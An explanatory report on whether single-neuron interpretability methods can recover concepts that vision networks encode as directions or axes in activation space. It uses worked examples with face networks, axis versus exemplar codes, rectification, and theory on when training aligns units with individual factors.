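# Can single-neuron interpretability recover concepts coded as axes in vision networks?

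## Units, directions and two ways of coding a concept

Single-neuron interpretability is a family of methods for explaining an artificial neural network one neuron at a time. A researcher finds out which inputs make a neuron respond and gives it a short label, such as "dog faces" or "curved edges". The approach resembles an older idea in neuroscience, the single neuron doctrine, which holds that individual sensory neurons stand for meaningful features. For image networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern effort to visualizations from 2014 that showed early layers responding to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns.

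Single-neuron labels work best if each concept has its own neuron. A concept may instead correspond to a pattern across hundreds of neurons, along which activity varies gradually. Whether single-neuron labels can recover such a concept depends partly on geometry, which is easy to see in a network that processes faces.

### A face network and its activation space

A vision network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit is one artificial neuron or, in the convolutional networks common in vision, one channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same filter all over the image. ("Cell" is best kept for the neurons that physiologists record in brains.) Every unit computes a number, called its activation or response, from the outputs of the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the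 network does its task well, and nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to.

*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) examines a 101-layer network trained to tell people apart on about 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. The top layer has 512 units, so the network turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers. Two photographs count as showing the same person when their lists are similar enough.

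If the 512 numbers serve as coordinates, each photograph becomes a point in a space of 512 dimensions, the activation space of that layer. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of units. To read an activation vector **a** along a direction **u**, one multiplies each unit's response by its weight and adds up the results:

**a**·**u** = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a₅₁₂u₅₁₂

A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Unit 1 is the direction (1, 0, 0, …), unit 2 is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. With only two units, a face at the point (3, 1) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which neither unit produces by itself. The usual measure of how well a unit lines up with a direction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

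There is no general reason for meaningful directions to coincide with units. Parde and colleagues point out that any set of perpendicular axes would separate identities as well as any other. Some layers, however, do give features a reason to line up with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, describes such layers as having a "privileged basis". In the face network, meaningful directions mostly did not line up with units. On average, differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variance in a unit's responses, while gender accounted for 0.45% and viewpoint for 0.2%. Yet a simple linear method using all 512 units classified gender correctly 91.1% of the time and estimated head angle to within 7.35 degrees. With a random 32 of the units, the estimate of head angle was no better than chance.

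Parde and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which describes the same space with new perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Identity information lay mostly in the first 150 or so directions, gender between about 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. Each of the 512 units was about equally similar to directions from all three ranges. A physiologist who recorded from these units one by one would call most of them "identity-tuned" and would find none tuned to viewpoint, although the layer carries viewpoint quite precisely. The exact percentages depend on how much the heads in the test photographs turned. The mixing of attributes within units does not seem to be an artifact of the photographs, since it showed up in the directions themselves.

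### The ramp and the bump

Activation space describes how the network responds to a face, while a feature space describes the face itself, using measured properties of the image as coordinates. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, built a 120-parameter feature space for monkey faces. Some parameters give the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and the rest describe the texture that remains after differences in shape are removed.

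In an axis code, a cell or unit responds in proportion to the position of a face along one line in feature space. She and colleagues write this as

r = **c**·**f** + c₀

where r is the response, **f** holds the features of the face, c₀ is a constant, and **c** gives the preferred axis, the line along which the response rises. A change to the face at right angles to **c** adds nothing to **c**·**f** and so leaves r where it was. All such changes together form the null space. A feature space of 120 dimensions has a null space of 119, so faces that look very different can produce the same response. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, constructed such faces for cells in monkeys.

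In an exemplar code the response depends on the distance from one particular item. Giese and Leopold (2005), in *Physiologically inspired neural model for the encoding of face spaces*, model it with a Gaussian curve:

r = C exp(−|**f** − **f**ₖ|² / 2η²)

Here **f**ₖ is the stored face, C sets the largest response, and η sets how quickly the response falls as a face differs more from the stored one in any respect.

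The difference is easy to see with a single property, such as eye height. In *What shape are the neural response functions underlying opponent coding*, a study of how people perceive faces, Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010) shifted the eyes by up to 50 pixels from their average height. The responses below are invented. One unit has the ramp r = 10 + 0.2h, where h is the shift in eye height in pixels, and the other has a bump of width η = 10 centred on a face with h = 10.

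| Eye height (pixels from average) | Axis code: ramp | Exemplar code: bump |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | 0.0 |
| −25 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 12.1 |
| +10 | 12 | 20.0 |
| +25 | 15 | 6.5 |
| +50 | 20 | 0.0 |

The usual way to label a unit is to collect its top-activating images, those in a dataset to which it responds most, and write down what they share. This makes sense for the bump, because its response is informative mainly near the peak. For the ramp, these images show only one end of the range of eye heights. Middling responses carry just as much information about eye height, but a label based on the top images, such as "startled people", doesn't reflect that.

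To establish an axis code, one has to vary the face off the axis as well as along it, because other kinds of unit can also produce a rising curve along the axis. Giese and Leopold also describe a "norm-referenced" unit, whose response depends on how a face differs from the average face. In the simplest version of their formula, the response is proportional to **d**·**n** + |**d**|, where **d** is the difference from the average and **n** is the unit's own direction. This response rises steadily along **n**, as it would in an axis code, but |**d**| also grows when the face becomes unusual in any other way, so the unit has no flat null space.

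Cao and colleagues (2025) use "exemplar" more strictly, for a model in which cells are highly selective yet visually invariant. A cell that responds to one person both from the front and in profile would not have a single bump in a space of image measurements, because the two pictures lie far apart there. It would need a bump in a space where pictures of the same person already lie close together.

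A unit's preferred axis lies in feature space, while the direction that codes a concept lies in activation space. Suppose every unit in a layer has an axis code, each with its own **c**. Raising the eyes moves the face along some line **g** in feature space and changes each unit's response by **c**·**g**. Together, these changes form a direction in activation space, which is how the layer codes eye height. The layer can do this even if no unit has eye height as its preferred axis.

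### Concepts that are changes and concepts that survive them

If one person's head turns while everything else stays fixed, the activations move from **a** to a new point, and the direction of that movement is the transformation axis for viewpoint. Other properties, such as age or lighting, have their own transformation axes. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, rendered 140 scanned heads at five angles for a network of the same design. In a flattened map of its activation space, the views of each head lay in order, "like beads on a chain". Such a map can distort distances, so it does not show that the chains are straight or that they are parallel across heads. Calling the movement an axis assumes that they are at least roughly straight and parallel.

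Two sorts of concept bear opposite relations to this axis. Viewpoint is itself a change, and so is age. A direction that codes viewpoint has to pick up movement along the transformation axis, and a unit that stays the same while the head turns carries no information about viewpoint at all. Identity is what survives the change. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simple and complex cells revisited*, speak of "identity-preserving transformations", changes of position, size or pose that leave the object the same object. If **w** is the direction along which one reads identity and **t** is the transformation axis, then turning the head by an amount v gives

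**w**·(**a** + v**t**) = **w**·**a** + v(**w**·**t**)

and the reading stays put for every v only if **w**·**t** = 0, that is, if **w** lies at right angles to **t**.

A unit whose response increases as a face turns is useful to anyone looking for viewpoint, but viewpoint confounds that response for anyone looking for identity. Ageing can likewise be the concept of interest in one study and a nuisance in another that tries to match a passport photograph to a traveller ten years older.

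The condition applies to the reading direction **w**, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the identity changes. Suppose that replacing one person with another moves the activations along **p**, at an angle θ to **t**. We can still choose a **w** at right angles to **t**, but the difference between the two people along **w** is then only sin θ times its full length. No signal is lost when θ is 90 degrees, but half is lost at 30 degrees, while the noise stays as large as before. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, simulated such a case with two binary properties. A linear classifier trained on only a few noisy examples did worse when the two coding directions were not perpendicular, even though a flat boundary could still separate the classes.

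Lindsey and Issa distinguish three ways a layer that codes identity can treat another property, such as viewpoint. In an invariant code, changing the viewpoint hardly moves the activations. In a factorized code, it may move them a long way, but at right angles to the directions that distinguish one object from another, so both properties remain readable. In an entangled code, it also moves them along those directions, and the two properties interfere.

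Factorization is a property of a whole layer. It can arise because some units code identity and others code viewpoint, in which case labeling units one by one has a good chance of recovering both concepts. But Lindsey and Issa note that units that respond to both can produce it equally well, provided the directions for identity and viewpoint are perpendicular. A layer can then code identity separately from viewpoint even if every unit's response changes as the head turns.

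### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a unit that responds to both cats and cars. A unit that codes an axis can also seem polysemantic, because two faces at the far end of its preferred axis may have nothing in common except their position along it.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by using overlapping directions. A layer of 512 units can hold at most 512 perpendicular directions. Any more must overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of another. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small artificial networks do store features this way under some conditions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*,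 Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in an image network whose top-activating images resembled one another more than those of single units did. This is consistent with superposition, but it would also be true if the network had stored a modest number of concepts at an angle to its units. For example, if two concepts in a layer of two units are rotated 45 degrees from the units, both units are polysemantic even though the layer has room for both concepts.

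A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express another network's activations as sums of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list. Researchers adopted it because, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The method's problems, according to Barez and colleagues, include directions that never become active, duplicate directions, single concepts split over several directions, and lists that differ from one training run to the next. The case against single units is also still open, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain neurons in language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse description is one that needs few elements. The finding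 does not establish whether any of those elements matches a concept a person would name, or whether the same is true of vision networks.

### What a labelled unit would have to get right

A label can also fail for reasons unrelated to geometry. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz separates the extension of a concept (the things that fall under it) from its meaning, and notes that a set of example images covers only a small part of the extension. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the examples.

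Asking whether single-unit methods "recover" an axis therefore runs together three questions, which call for different evidence:

1. Does any unit line up with the axis? This is a matter of measurement, and no label comes into it. One compares the unit's direction with the concept's direction, or checks how closely the unit's response follows the property.
2. Does the label given to that unit name the concept? A unit might follow eye height perfectly and still end up as "startled people", because those were the faces at the top of the list.
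3. Does the label hold when the image is transformed? For identity, the response should stay the same as the head turns or the light changes. For viewpoint, it should follow the turn of the head, and do so in the same way for different people.

A label that passes one of these tests may fail the others. In the face network of Parde and colleagues, "identity" fairly describes what most affects a typical unit's response, but the unit does not align with any particular identity direction. A label that fits every photograph in a collection may still fail the third test, because ordinary photographs seldom vary one thing at a time. To find out whether a unit responds to the person or the pose, researchers have to hold one constant while varying the other.

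## Theory: what one unit's label captures when the concept is an axis

A unit can follow an axis perfectly and still get a misleading label. How misleading the label is depends largely on how many properties the axis combines, as a little algebra shows. The axis code is r = **c**·**f** + c₀, where **c** is the preferred axis. The exemplar code is r = C exp(−|**f** − **f**ₖ|² / 2η²), where **f**ₖ is the stored item.

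### What each code leaves unchanged

Suppose that someone alters an image so that its properties go from **f** to **f** + **d**. In the axis code the response changes by

(**c**·(**f** + **d**) + c₀) − (**c**·**f** + c₀) = **c**·**d**

The starting image has cancelled out, so if **c**·**d** = 0, the alteration has no effect on the response to any image. Such alterations make up the null space. Multiplying one by ten or adding two together also leaves the response unchanged.

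The ramp doesn't have to be straight. When Chang and Tsao fitted an axis model to their cells, they passed **c**·**f** through a cubic curve. The null space stays the same because the curve acts only on **c**·**f**. If the curve always rises, the images also stay in the same order, a fact that She and colleagues used to rule out simple explanations of how cells respond to familiar faces. A unit's top-activating images are therefore the same whether its ramp is straight, curved or nearly flat until the very end, so we can't use them to determine the ramp's shape.

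For the exemplar code, write **e** for the difference **f** − **f**ₖ between the image and the stored item. Adding **d** takes the squared distance from |**e**|² to |**e**|² + 2**e**·**d** + |**d**|², so the response stays the same only if

2**e**·**d** + |**d**|² = 0

This condition contains **e**, so it depends on the starting image. The images that share a response form a sphere around the stored item, and an alteration that moves one image to another point on the sphere will move most others off it. Doubling an alteration that worked increases the squared distance from the stored item by 2|**d**|², which lowers the response. At the stored item, where **e** = 0, every alteration lowers the response. An exemplar unit can have a null space like that of an axis code only if its measure of distance completely ignores some property, such as the position of the face in the picture.

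Almost every unit in a vision network computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below before applying its nonlinearity, and *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022) calls this the default form of axis-based coding. But that axis lies in the activation space of the layer below. In this report, a unit has an axis code only if its response is linear in properties of the image, such as age, and this is not guaranteed after several layers of nonlinear processing.

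### Two properties spread over two units

Take two properties of a face: viewpoint v, meaning how far the head turns to the right, and age a. Assume that they are independent and normally distributed, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. A layer has two units:

unit 1 = 0.8v + 0.6a

unit 2 = −0.6v + 0.8a

Neither unit follows age alone, but a weighted sum of them does:

0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 = (0.48 − 0.48)v + (0.36 + 0.64)a = a

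With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the same two units return viewpoint exactly. Nothing about either property is missing from the layer.

Suppose a labeller collects the 0.5% of images that activate unit 1 most strongly. Network Dissection, an early labelling method, uses the same fraction but applies the cut-off to positions within images. The top 0.5% of a normal distribution begins at 2.576 standard deviations above the mean and averages φ(2.576)/0.005 = 2.89, where φ is the normal density. Because viewpoint and age are independent, the average of each among the top images is its weight times 2.89, which gives 0.8 × 2.89 = 2.3 standard deviations for viewpoint and 0.6 × 2.89 = 1.7 for age. Fewer than 2% of these images show anyone younger than average, so the labeller would write "old faces in profile".

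The label describes those pictures well but the unit poorly. The unit's response is 1.6 both for a well-turned face of average age (v = 2, a = 0) and for an old face looking nearly straight ahead (v = 0.5, a = 2).

An exemplar unit could get the same label, and for that unit the label would be accurate. Suppose its stored face has v = 2.3 and a = 1.7, the average of unit 1's top images. The 0.5% of faces it responds to most all lie within about 0.7 standard deviations of the stored face, so they closely resemble one another. Age varies more among unit 1's top images, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, not much less than in the whole population. A careful labeller might notice the wider spread but would probably still use the same words.

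### Fifty properties in one unit

Next, suppose a unit gives equal weight to 50 independent properties. Each weight is 1/√50, or about 0.14, so that the response has variance 1. The top 0.5% of images still average 2.89 standard deviations along the axis, but only 2.89/√50 = 0.41 on any one property.

That is weak evidence, because only about 66% of the top images lie above the average for each property, compared with 50% of all images. In a grid of twelve top images, about eight would be above average, where chance would give six. Although the unit is perfectly linear, its top images are almost as different from one another as random faces are. Two random faces in this space are typically 10 units apart (the square root of 2 × 50), and two of the unit's top images are about 9.9 apart.

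An exemplar unit in the same space behaves differently. If its stored face is about as unusual as a typical face, the 0.5% of random faces that activate it most lie roughly 8 apart. These are not close matches, because random faces are sparse in fifty dimensions. But if the dataset contains other pictures with nearly the same properties as the stored face, those pictures rank highest, and what they share is easy to see.

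Real cells probably fall between the two-property and fifty-property cases. Chang and Tsao described faces by 50 dimensions and found that a cell was significantly tuned to 6.1 of them on average, not counting any tuning too weak to detect. With six equal weights, the top images would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on each property, and about nine in ten would be above the mean for any given property. A labeller could notice this if the properties had names, but most dimensions in this face space don't. The first shape dimension, for example, changed the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together.

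The number of properties a unit "mixes" also depends on the coordinates. If we rotate the face space so that its first coordinate runs along **c**, the fifty-property unit responds to one property and not to the other 49. It seems mixed because English has words for age and viewpoint but none for that combination.

The top images still contain enough information to recover the axis. A dataset of 50,000 images has 250 in the top 0.5%, and averaging over those 250 gives a sampling error of about 0.06 on each property, small enough to detect a shift of 0.41. Chang and Tsao found their cells' axes by similar averaging, using all the faces they had shown and weighting each by the cell's response. This method requires measured properties for every image, which someone looking at a page of photographs doesn't have.

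### Rectification keeps half an axis

Many vision networks rectify their units, setting negative responses to zero and passing positive ones on. A rectified unit computes max(0, **c**·**f** + c₀). With c₀ = 0, the unit outputs exactly zero for half of all images in the example above, so it no longer distinguishes among them.

The sum that recovered age now breaks. A young face turned to the right, with v = 1 and a = −1, gives 0.2 in unit 1 and −1.4 in unit 2. Rectification turns the second number into 0, so the sum comes to 0.12, far from the true age of −1. To get the rest of the axis back, the layer needs two more units with the opposite weights. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) writes the repair as h = h₊ − h₋: the signed response h equals the rectified response of a unit minus that of its opposite. Age then takes four units:

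| Unit, before rectification | Average viewpoint of top images | Average age of top images | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8v + 0.6a | +2.3 | +1.7 | old faces in right profile |
| −0.8v − 0.6a | −2.3 | −1.7 | young faces in left profile |
| −0.6v + 0.8a | −1.7 | +2.3 | very old faces, turned left |
| 0.6v − 0.8a | +1.7 | −2.3 | very young faces, turned right |

The layer encodes faces along two continuous scales. The last column lists neither scale, so anyone reading it would think the layer sorts faces into four categories.

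Trained networks contain pairs of filters that point in nearly opposite directions. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) took each filter in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and looked for the filter in the same layer that was closest to its opposite. In the first layer, nearly every filter had a close opposite, while random filters did not. They then built networks that keep the positive and negative parts of each filter's output as two separate units, so the network doesn't need to learn opposite filters. The pairing disappeared, as we would expect if rectification had caused it. A network with half as many filters, and so the same number of units, reduced error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 10.2% to 9.4%.

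In AlexNet, the pairing between units with opposite preferences weakened layer by layer. A labeller who labels a unit deep in a network "old faces in right profile" may therefore not find a single unit that represents the opposite. Several units may share the other half of the axis, or the network may have kept only one half because its task doesn't require the other.

A negative c₀ makes a rectified unit look even more selective. If the unit responds only above 2 standard deviations, it does not respond to about 98% of images. Wherever it does respond, it has the full null space of an axis code, even though it looks like a detector for a few particular faces.

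### How the labels go wrong

Three errors follow from this. The mildest is to name one pole of an axis instead of the axis, as the label "startled people" does for eye height. If the response is normally distributed, even the best possible yes-or-no label of this kind, one that applies to exactly the top 0.5% of images, accounts for only about 4% of the variance. For unit 1, age alone would account for 36% and viewpoint alone for 64%.

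In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on a network comes from activations below the top of its range. They set each unit of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 2% for about 10%, and the top half for 77%. An image near the top matters several times more than a typical one, but most of the effect comes from images outside the top 2%. One would expect roughly this result if later layers used the unit's whole range of activation, or if the unit responded to different concepts at different levels. At least one unit seems to do the latter, responding most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

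*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses a model trained on images and text to label units, has the same difficulty. It reports that its labels fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but that images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often show quite different concepts. Labels for colours continued to fit better than labels for high-level concepts. Part of the reason for the mismatch may be that the dataset has too few images of any one object to fill the top 5%.

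Labelling both ends of an axis helps only if someone then connects the labels. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* connects them for brain cells, defining an axis by the images that excite a cell most and least. In networks, researchers sometimes count the two signs of a unit's activation as separate "poles". In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most units are easy to understand, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives the figure as about 90% of poles having one main job. A unit that followed age would count as two such poles, "old" and "young", even if nobody had labelled the axis "age". Two poles aren't enough to describe units in some newer language models. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe units with two signed inputs, whose four combinations of signs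 can differ considerably in function.

"Old faces in profile" is a different kind of error. It names a conjunction, which requires both parts, but the unit computes a sum, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The top images don't show this because a face can hardly rank among them without being high on both. Among faces that give unit 1 a weaker response of 1, however, about 23% are younger than average. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a practical case in which the most activating images for an output unit did not reveal a bias the model was known to have learned, but images from the middle of the activation range did.

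Correlations in the dataset can also produce a conjunction in the label. If grey hair has a correlation of 0.5 with age, the top images for a unit that tracks only age will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in grey hair. The label "grey-haired old people" then includes grey hair, even though the unit gives it no weight. Better sampling across the unit's range of responses won't fix this, because grey hair tends to increase with age throughout that range.

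Oikarinen and Weng replace the single label with a weighted sum, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, and fit the weights to the whole range of responses. A weighted sum is the right form for unit 1, but a graded property such as age has to enter as the probability that a word such as "old" applies, and that probability stops rising once a face is plainly old. The method also allows at most ten concepts per unit. For the unit with 50 equal weights, ten correctly chosen properties would account for only a fifth of the variance.

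The third error is to dismiss such a linear unit as uninterpretable or polysemantic because its top images have nothing in common. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a unit whose top images were a mix of apples and sports. They grouped the top 100 images by distance in activation space and gave each group its own direction. Eight participants spotted the odd image out every time, so the groups made sense to people. But this doesn't show that the unit encodes two concepts. A perfectly linear unit would produce the same two groups if the dataset contained a clump of apples and a clump of playing fields, both far up the unit's axis but well apart in its null space. The number of concepts found also depends on how far apart the groups have to be. For another unit, which responded to underwater scenes, changing this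 distance made the method find either one concept or two (general underwater scenes and scuba divers). O'Mahony and colleagues took this as a hint that concepts may vary continuously.

Some units have been judged uninterpretable because of the network they were in and the tools used to study them. Researchers found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that much early work used. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, and reports that 99 to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret in an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data. The response of an easily interpreted unit may still be either a ramp or a bump.

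### Measurements that tell a ramp from a bump

Without further assumptions, a unit's top-activating images don't determine how it responds to other images. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves this for images that maximize a unit's response and notes that the proofs extend to the most activating images in a dataset. If we assume linearity, for example, averages over the top images reveal the whole axis, but that assumption has to be tested by other means.

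Moving an image off the axis separates the codes most clearly. The next table compares unit 1 with an exemplar unit that stores the face v = 2.4, a = 1.8, which lies 3 standard deviations along unit 1's axis. The exemplar unit's response is a bump of width η = 1 and peak 100.

| Face | Viewpoint | Age | Unit 1 (ramp) | Exemplar unit (bump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway to the stored face | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 32 |
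| Stored face | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3 | 100 |
| Farther along the axis | 3.2 | 2.4 | 4 | 61 |
| Off the axis, older | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3 | 14 |
| Off the axis, more turned | 3.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 14 |

Both responses rise from the average face to the stored one. Beyond the stored face, the bump code's response falls, but few photographs lie that far out. The faces in the last two rows distinguish the codes without being that extreme along the axis. The bump code's response to them differs by a factor of seven from its response to the stored face, while the axis code's response does not change.

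Chang and Tsao measured this by fitting a bell curve to a cell's responses along directions at right angles to its axis, then dividing the curve's height at a fixed distance from the centre by its height at the centre. A ratio near 1 means the null space is flat, and a lower ratio means it has a bump. Flatness can also have causes other than axis coding. For example, a cell may not respond to any shape dimension, so for cells in a region that mainly coded texture, they ran the test only on texture dimensions. A bump may also be stretched so far in some directions that it looks flat there, so they ran the same analysis on simulated exemplar units with bumps up to eight times longer in one direction than another. Finally, they constructed new faces for individual cells, varying them along the axis and off it, and compared the responses.

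A simpler check uses only the distances among a unit's top images. Small distances suggest a bump, or what *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* calls region-based coding, in which a unit responds to a group of people whose faces lie close together in feature space. Distances close to those between random images suggest an axis that combines many properties, although a unit that responds at random would produce them too. Ruling out random responses requires predicting the unit's responses to images not used in the fit. Chang and Tsao fitted an axis model and an exemplar model, each with a cubic output function, to the responses to 1,900 faces and compared their predictions for another 100.

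No such comparison can rule out every exemplar. The exemplar formula factors into

r = C exp(−|**f**ₖ|²/2η²) × exp(**f**·**f**ₖ/η²) × exp(−|**f**|²/2η²)

If the bump is very wide compared with the spread of the images, the last factor stays close to 1, and the response depends on the image only through **f**·**f**ₖ. This is an axis code in which the response rises along a curve instead of a straight line. A wide bump around a point far outside the range of real faces is therefore practically the same as an axis. In their fits, Chang and Tsao limited the stored face to twice the average distance of real faces from the centre, so they tested exemplars that could pass for faces, though rather odd ones. One could show a unit ever more extreme faces to see whether its response eventually falls, but at some point the pictures stop looking like faces, and it becomes unclear what a response to them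 would mean.

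## Theory: when training lines single units up with concepts

In the earlier example, two units each combined viewpoint and age, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Those weights were chosen for easy arithmetic, and training might just as well have produced one unit for viewpoint and another for age. The outcome depends largely on what the layer does to each unit separately and on which combinations of properties appear in the training images.

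### A linear layer can use any coordinates

Take a network that only multiplies and adds, so that its output is **W**₂**W**₁**x**, where **x** is the image and **W**₁**x** holds the activations of a hidden layer. Let **R** be a rotation of that layer's activation space and **R**ᵀ the reverse rotation. Then

**W**₂**W**₁**x** = (**W**₂**R**ᵀ)(**RW**₁)**x**

The network on the right gives the same output as the original for every image, although each of its hidden units is a mixture of the original units. The usual sum-of-squares penalties on weights or activations don't distinguish the two networks either, because rotation preserves lengths. The training loss would therefore be the same whether viewpoint and age each had their own unit or were mixed 0.8 to 0.6.

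When a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, the choice of axes affects what the network computes. Researchers call this having a privileged basis. For example, rectification turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0), losing the second value. If we first rotate the space by 45 degrees, the same point has the coordinates (1.41, 0), which rectification leaves unchanged. We can still reorder the units, or double one unit's response and halve its outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes, but we can't rotate the axes freely.

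Privileged coordinates are not necessarily meaningful. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) describe as a hypothesis the idea that unit-by-unit nonlinearities also encourage independent features to line up with units. They point out that in many circumstances networks learn features that don't.

### The cost of staying above zero

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the hypothesis for layers that respond linearly to the underlying factors. They started from two biological facts, that a brain cell can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

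Let viewpoint v and age a be independent, with each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that responds to viewpoint alone needs a baseline of 1 to stay non-negative, so its response is v + 1. The mixed unit 0.8v + 0.6a can fall as low as −1.4, because some faces combine the lowest viewpoint with the lowest age, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. The average energy of a unit is its mean squared response, which equals its variance plus the square of its baseline:

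- Two separate units: 2 × (0.33 + 1²) = 2.67
- Two mixed units: 2 × (0.33 + 1.4²) = 4.59

Both pairs carry the same information, but the mixed pair uses 72% more energy. The difference comes from the baselines, which are needed only because responses can't be negative. Without that constraint, both pairs would use the same energy, by the rotation argument above.

The first theorem generalizes this to any number of independent factors with equal variances and the same symmetric range. If the total variance of the layer's responses is fixed, the lowest-energy non-negative linear code has at most one factor per unit. In the second theorem, the network receives only mixtures of the factors and must predict its input exactly. This theorem also assumes that the mixing keeps the factors at right angles and that the layer's readout weights have a fixed total size. Its published version omitted some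 assumptions the proof needs, including that the layer is linear in the factors. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it and supplied a counterexample to the original statement.

Several units may share a factor, since four copies at half strength incur the same total penalty as one unit at full strength. Each copy's response rises steadily from zero at one end of the factor's range to its maximum at the other, so each copy encodes the whole axis rather than half of it.

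In simulations with six independent factors, Whittington and colleagues found that shallow linear networks gave each factor its own units only when they combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not achieve this. When the input was a nonlinear function of the factors, the early layers of a deep network mixed the factors and the later layers separated them. The constraints also separated the factors in pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, and adding rectification alone improved the separation in a beta-VAE, the kind of network that neuroscientists have compared with face cells in monkeys.

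An ordinary image classifier only partly meets these conditions. It usually has rectified units and a penalty on weights, but no penalty on activity. The properties of its training photographs also don't vary independently, whereas those of the simulated scenes did.

### Correlation matters less than missing combinations

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, dropped the assumption of independence. They considered a linear network that must reproduce its factors exactly, with non-negative responses and penalties on activity and weights, and derived a necessary and sufficient condition for every unit to follow a single factor. For two properties s₁ and s₂, measured from their averages, the condition is that for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂

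(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

The left side is the loss for a mixed unit and the right side is the loss for two separate units, with shared terms cancelled. The mixed unit's minimum depends on which extremes occur together in the data.

Suppose, for example, that the people in a dataset are aged 20 to 80, with an average of 50, and that their hair ranges from no grey to fully grey, with an average halfway between. Age and greyness are each scaled to run from −1 to 1. Each has the variance of a uniform distribution, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The dataset contains every combination except those in which greyness exceeds age by more than some limit m, since few people go grey very young. The mixed unit most likely to save energy responds to age minus greyness, because the missing people would have produced its lowest responses. Its energy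 term is m² − 0.33, where the 0.33 comes from the correlation.

| Youngest fully grey person | Limit m | Cost of mixed unit | Cost of separate units | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.67 | 2 | separate |
| 30 | 1.67 | 2.44 | 2 | separate |
| 40 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 2 | mixed |

The change comes at about 34. It would come at 38 with no correlation and at 32 with a correlation of 0.8, so the correlation has only a modest effect. If all four extreme combinations occur, separate units are always more efficient unless the two properties are perfectly correlated.

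The mixed unit in the last row would respond most to old people with dark hair. A labeller might mistake it for a hair-dye detector, when the layer is using it to represent age and hair colour efficiently.

Dorrell and colleagues also state the condition geometrically. An ellipse is computed from the factors' lowest values and covariances, and a boundary is drawn around the data points like a stretched rubber band. The units separate the factors if and only if the ellipse fits inside the boundary. A single data point can determine whether it fits, and in a simulation, removing one point turned a separated code into a mixed one. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring exact reproduction. When the network could trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very rare points, so in practice one photograph of a grey-haired 20-year-old would probably not keep age and hair colour in separate units.

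The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one task, the network had to report which region of an image contained the single lit pixel and where the pixel lay within that region. Removing the corners of the joint distribution made the units mix the two properties. Introducing an equally strong statistical dependence while keeping the corners caused much less mixing. An autoencoder trained on realistic rendered images behaved similarly, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers because it used a method designed to separate factors.

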